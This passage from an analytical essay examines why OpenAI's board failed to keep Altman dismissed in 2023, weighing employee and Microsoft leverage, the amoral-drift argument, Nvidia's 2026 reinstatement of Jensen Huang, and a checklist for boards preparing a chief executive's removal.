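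Murati has since explained her actions, saying at a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Toner was less kind in testimony for Musk's lawsuit, saying that Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realise that the outcome depended on her. Before Friday, nobody had made sure that Murati would stand by the decision once people started to object. If Toner is right, this was one of the board's most damaging mistakes and one of the easiest to avoid.

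### Monday to Wednesday: the letter and the agreement

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and Pachocki and others were to join them. The same day, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees, or 97%, signed it. Murati was the first to sign, according to 中国企业家杂志, and Sutskever signed too. The signatories complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations.

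The board still had the legal powers it had on Friday. Four directors remained, three of them had not publicly changed their minds, and no investor or employee could remove them. They could have let the staff leave and continued with a much smaller organisation, and the nonprofit's mission could in principle have survived the loss of the company. But Microsoft's offer meant that most of OpenAI's researchers would then have kept building the same kind of models, under the same leader, at a company where the nonprofit had no say. For directors worried about Altman's candour, this was worse than having him back on conditions.

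Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed on a new board of three. Taylor would chair it, Summers would join, and D'Angelo would stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but not to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

These terms were better for the directors than a plain defeat. Altman had insisted several times that everyone who had voted against him should leave, yet D'Angelo stayed. Bloomberg News had reported on Sunday that Altman's return required the board to clear him of wrongdoing, but he got an investigation instead. The directors could still refuse to sign, so they had leverage in the negotiation even when hardly anyone at OpenAI supported them.

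### Why the employees and Microsoft had so much influence

OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell shares to investors led by Thrive, at a price that valued the company at about $86bn. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer had $1m of shares to sell and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returned but only a 30% chance otherwise. His return would then raise her expected proceeds from the sale by $600,000. Microsoft's job offer made it less risky for her to threaten to resign, because she would have had another job at once.

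OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing and money. Microsoft had committed about $13bn, part of it as computing credits. A developer cannot move a large training run to another supplier in a week, so the directors had to consider what would happen if Microsoft became less helpful, whether or not it made any threats. Microsoft had reason to want stability, since it sold products built on OpenAI's models and its share price fell after the announcement.

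Altman's standing with the staff was the third source of pressure, and it is the hardest to separate from the other two. In a November 2026 podcast reported by Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), he said the employees' support was not about him specifically, and credited it to having brought together people who cared about the same mission. Toner said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. Both accounts can be true, since different people among the 745 may have had different motives.

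### The amoral-drift argument

Hart and Zingales described amoral drift, the gradual loss of a social mission, with listed companies in mind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shareholder owns ten shares worth $100 each in a company that avoids polluting. A bidder offers $110 a share and plans to raise profits by polluting. If the decision were hers alone, she would turn down the $100 gain, because she would give up $500 to prevent the damage. But if there is only one chance in a thousand that her shares will decide the matter, she counts the damage as 50 cents and sells. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder wins even if most of them would have preferred a clean company. Directors who foresee this may let the company pollute to avoid a takeover.

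The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of shareholders but left themselves open to pressure from "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers whom the companies could not easily replace and to whom they gave large stakes in their future profits. They have influence without votes because they can leave or stop supplying. The chapter predicts that they will push both companies towards profit whatever their boards' legal powers, and its main example is Altman's return to OpenAI.

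Much of the case fits. The investors had no votes but got the result they wanted, as did the employees, who had even less formal power. The directors overrode the investors on Friday, which is the danger Fried and Reiter warn of, but could not sustain the decision for a week.

The case is weaker evidence about motives. Nearly everyone who signed the letter stood to gain from the share sale, so we cannot tell from the signatures alone how many people signed for money and how many out of loyalty, fear or anger at the board's silence. Sutskever's motives are just as hard to judge, because he had the same large stake in OpenAI when he voted for the dismissal as when he signed the letter, although by Monday it was at much greater risk. Altman held no shares in the company, and he said on the podcast that this decision had been a mistake because it confused people.

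Hart and Zingales's reasoning also does not fully apply to a letter. A shareholder who sells to the bidder receives $110 a share, but an employee who adds her name to 600 others hardly changes the chance that the share sale goes ahead, so money gives her little reason to sign. She may worry much more about being one of the few who refused if Altman comes back. Once most colleagues had signed, that worry would have grown with each new name, so the final 97% may overstate how many employees had firm views about the board.

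Later events have not gone entirely as the chapter expected. After it appeared in March 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California kept the nonprofit in control of OpenAI's business, so outside enforcement can slow the drift or partly reverse it. The chapter itself cites research on foundation-owned companies, which are common in parts of Europe. They are fairly successful, and keeping the foundation's directors separate from the company's managers seems to help protect the mission.

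But the pressure has grown since 2023. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, more than fourteen times the value in the Thrive sale, so a dismissal that frightened investors would now put far more money at risk. According to the chapter, developers should give everyone they pay in shares as much attention as ordinary stockholders. A board could act on this before any crisis by promising that share sales will go ahead whoever is chief executive, as long as there are buyers.

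### Structure or poor execution

If the dismissal failed because the directors prepared badly, other boards can learn from their mistakes. If it failed because employees, investors and suppliers will always bring back a successful chief executive, better preparation would only have delayed the chief executive's return. A later case at Nvidia, the company that makes most of the chips used to train AI models, supports the second explanation.

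Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. The New York Times had reported allegations about his personal relationships, and the board was investigating whether a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. The dispute had nothing to do with AI safety, but Nvidia's board was in a stronger position than OpenAI's because Huang had resigned and it did not have to defend a dismissal. The finance chief, Colette Kress, also took over at once and did not publicly push for his return. On 17 November she told a television interviewer that the board had decided not to reinstate him.

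Five days later the directors voted unanimously to bring Jensen Huang back as chief executive, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). An open letter had drawn more than 200,000 signatures, about 10,000 of them from people the organisers identified as Nvidia employees. Within two days of the resignation, two investment firms with billions of dollars in Nvidia shares had written to ask the board to keep his return possible, The Korea Times' *'A handshake with Jensen'* (2026) reports. President Trump said his intervention had mattered.

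The board gave different reasons. It said it had met Huang and was satisfied with his candour, and that government officials had given it information that removed its national security concerns. If so, the directors changed their minds because the facts had changed, as a board should. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale was not persuaded. He has studied boards for five decades and has never seen a weaker one, according to *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”* (Tian, 2026).

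Nvidia had no social mission for its directors to protect and no unusual legal structure, so we can explain why its board gave way without amoral drift. Boards may find it very hard to part with a founder who is widely credited with the company's success. Constantz's *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback compares to return of Jobs, Altman* describes departures that lasted much longer. Twitter's board pushed out Jack Dorsey in 2008, and he did not return as chief executive until 2015. Steve Jobs left Apple after a power struggle in 1985 and was away for eleven years. Disney's directors removed Bob Chapek in 2022 as abruptly as OpenAI's removed Altman, but they had his predecessor, Bob Iger, ready to take over the same day. Boeing's dismissal of Muilenburg was not reversed either. The company was in deep trouble at the time, and few people outside it wanted him back.

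OpenAI's directors therefore faced a structural problem they could not have removed, because Altman was extremely successful and the people who depended on him could leave. Their own mistakes made it worse. They lost their interim chief executive in two days, gave the staff no evidence, and let Microsoft learn of the decision too late to take part in it. To use invented figures, better preparation might have raised the chance of a lasting dismissal from 10% to 40%, still below the 43% or so that the directors in the earlier example needed for the attempt to be worth making.

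### What to prepare before the vote

The invented company's directors, who gave their chief executive 90 days to improve, would start in a better position than OpenAI's board did, because they have auditors' reports on his statements and he has had to appoint a deputy from a list they approved. They would still need to arrange six things before they vote.

| What to prepare | What the board needs | Main risk |
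|---|---|---|
| A successor | Someone who knows the reasons, has agreed to serve for at least six months and will not try to bring the old chief executive back | The candidate may warn him, or exaggerate his faults to get the job |
| Evidence the board can publish | Two or three false statements, each confirmed by someone who heard it | Each interview adds a person who knows, and publication may expose a source or lead to a lawsuit |
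| Lawyers | A firm that has never worked for the chief executive, and a check of the bylaws and contracts | Lawyers may advise so much caution that the board misses its chance |
| Key staff | A list of the people the company cannot do without, and a director to call each of them in the first hour | They are often his closest allies and may tell him |
| The main partner | A promise to keep supplying computers and money, and not to hire the staff | It may side with him or prepare an offer of its own |
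| Regulators | A short factual notice as the decision takes effect | An early notice could start an inquiry that the board cannot control |

Leaks are the greatest danger in most of these rows, because a chief executive who learns of the plan can call a meeting, win over a director or organise the staff before the board acts. The danger depends on how many people know and for how long. If each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of revealing the plan on any given day, the chance of a leak is about 26% when three directors prepare for 20 days. Telling twelve other people at the start raises it to 78%, but telling them only on the last day raises it to about 30%.

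The directors should therefore do most of the preparation with very few people and bring in the rest at the end. Lawyers can join early because they have a duty of confidentiality and the board needs their advice on every other step. The successor needs to know at least several days ahead. Interim chief executives often hear only on the day of the vote, which leaves them no time to consider whether to side with the board. The board can begin interviews about the evidence as an ordinary inquiry into a particular false report, and it doesn't need to tell interviewees that a dismissal may follow.

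The board can tell the partner and the key staff the night before the dismissal or the same morning. OpenAI's board could have called Nadella on the Thursday evening. He might have warned Altman or asked for a delay, but he would have had less reason to treat the decision as an emergency. At a listed developer, such as Anthropic since November 2026, the news would also be inside information that the partner could not lawfully trade on, so the lawyers should prepare an agreement for the partner to accept before the call.

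The board also needs a plan for a leak. If the directors have the evidence, the successor and the statement ready before they tell key staff, they can vote on the evening the plan leaks. If they tell staff first, they may have to choose between acting unprepared and denying the plan.

Directors should expect the dispute to become personal. According to the New Yorker, Chesky sent a journalist negative information about OpenAI's board. Robison (2023) describes how Toner, then a 31-year-old academic little known outside the field, quickly acquired an unflattering reputation online. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had warned the directors they could breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart. She disagreed, because a nonprofit board's duty is to its mission. Directors can answer such a warning quickly if they have already asked their own lawyers about their duties.

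### WilmerHale's review

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation that Altman had accepted, and OpenAI announced the result in March 2024. According to the company's summary, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. They concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the board had been free to dismiss him, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, warning the people who mattered most to the company or letting Altman respond.

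The finding means only that the board did not have to dismiss Altman, though his supporters could read it as clearing him. It leaves open whether dismissing him was wise and whether everything he had told the directors was true. A review could reach the same conclusion about a chief executive who had misled his board several times in ways the board might reasonably have forgiven.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these the lawyers had in mind, because no written report appeared. The New Yorker wrote that many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings on the details, but a person involved disputed this. Companies often have good reasons to avoid a written report, since opposing lawyers may obtain it and witnesses may speak less freely. Musk had sued OpenAI weeks before the result came out.

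Even so, because there was no report, Kolter and Christiano, who joined after the review ended, could not look up which allegations WilmerHale had confirmed, rejected or left unsettled. In November 2023, while the outgoing directors still had bargaining power, they could have asked for the agreement to require a written report to every future director and a public summary listing the finding on each main allegation. Both documents could have left out witnesses' names.

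Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI announced the result, after less than four months off it. Keeping him off the board had been one of the old board's few gains, but the agreement evidently had not set how long he would stay off.

### The exchange in The Economist

In a May 2024 essay for The Economist, Toner and McCauley wrote that OpenAI had been a serious attempt by a company to govern itself, with a nonprofit board that could put the mission ahead of profit. Their experience had convinced them that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and they called on governments to regulate AI developers.

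Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days after the essay appeared. They rejected the former directors' claims about the company and cited WilmerHale's finding that worries about product safety had not led to the dismissal. They also said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman highly forthcoming.

The reply answers the essay's criticism of Altman better than its argument about incentives. Even if he was entirely open with his new board, the profit incentive could still keep a board from slowing the company down. Six months is also a short time in which to judge him, and lawyers were examining his conduct for about half of it. But Taylor and Summers saw him at work during that period, when Toner and McCauley no longer did.

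The former directors' argument has weaknesses too. They generalised from one company, and they had a personal interest in blaming incentives for a failure that WilmerHale attributed partly to their own haste. Shortly after the dismissal, Toner and her colleagues evidently still believed that a board could hold a developer to its mission. "Our goal in firing Sam was to strengthen OpenAI", Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023, in an interview that the Harvard Law Review's chapter quotes.

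Helen Toner's later proposals rely much less on directors. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, she said that hardly anyone controls the big AI companies at present. She wants them to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim. Such auditors would not depend on a board surviving a fight with its chief executive. They would also give directors evidence from people outside the dispute to show staff, which OpenAI's board lacked in November 2023.
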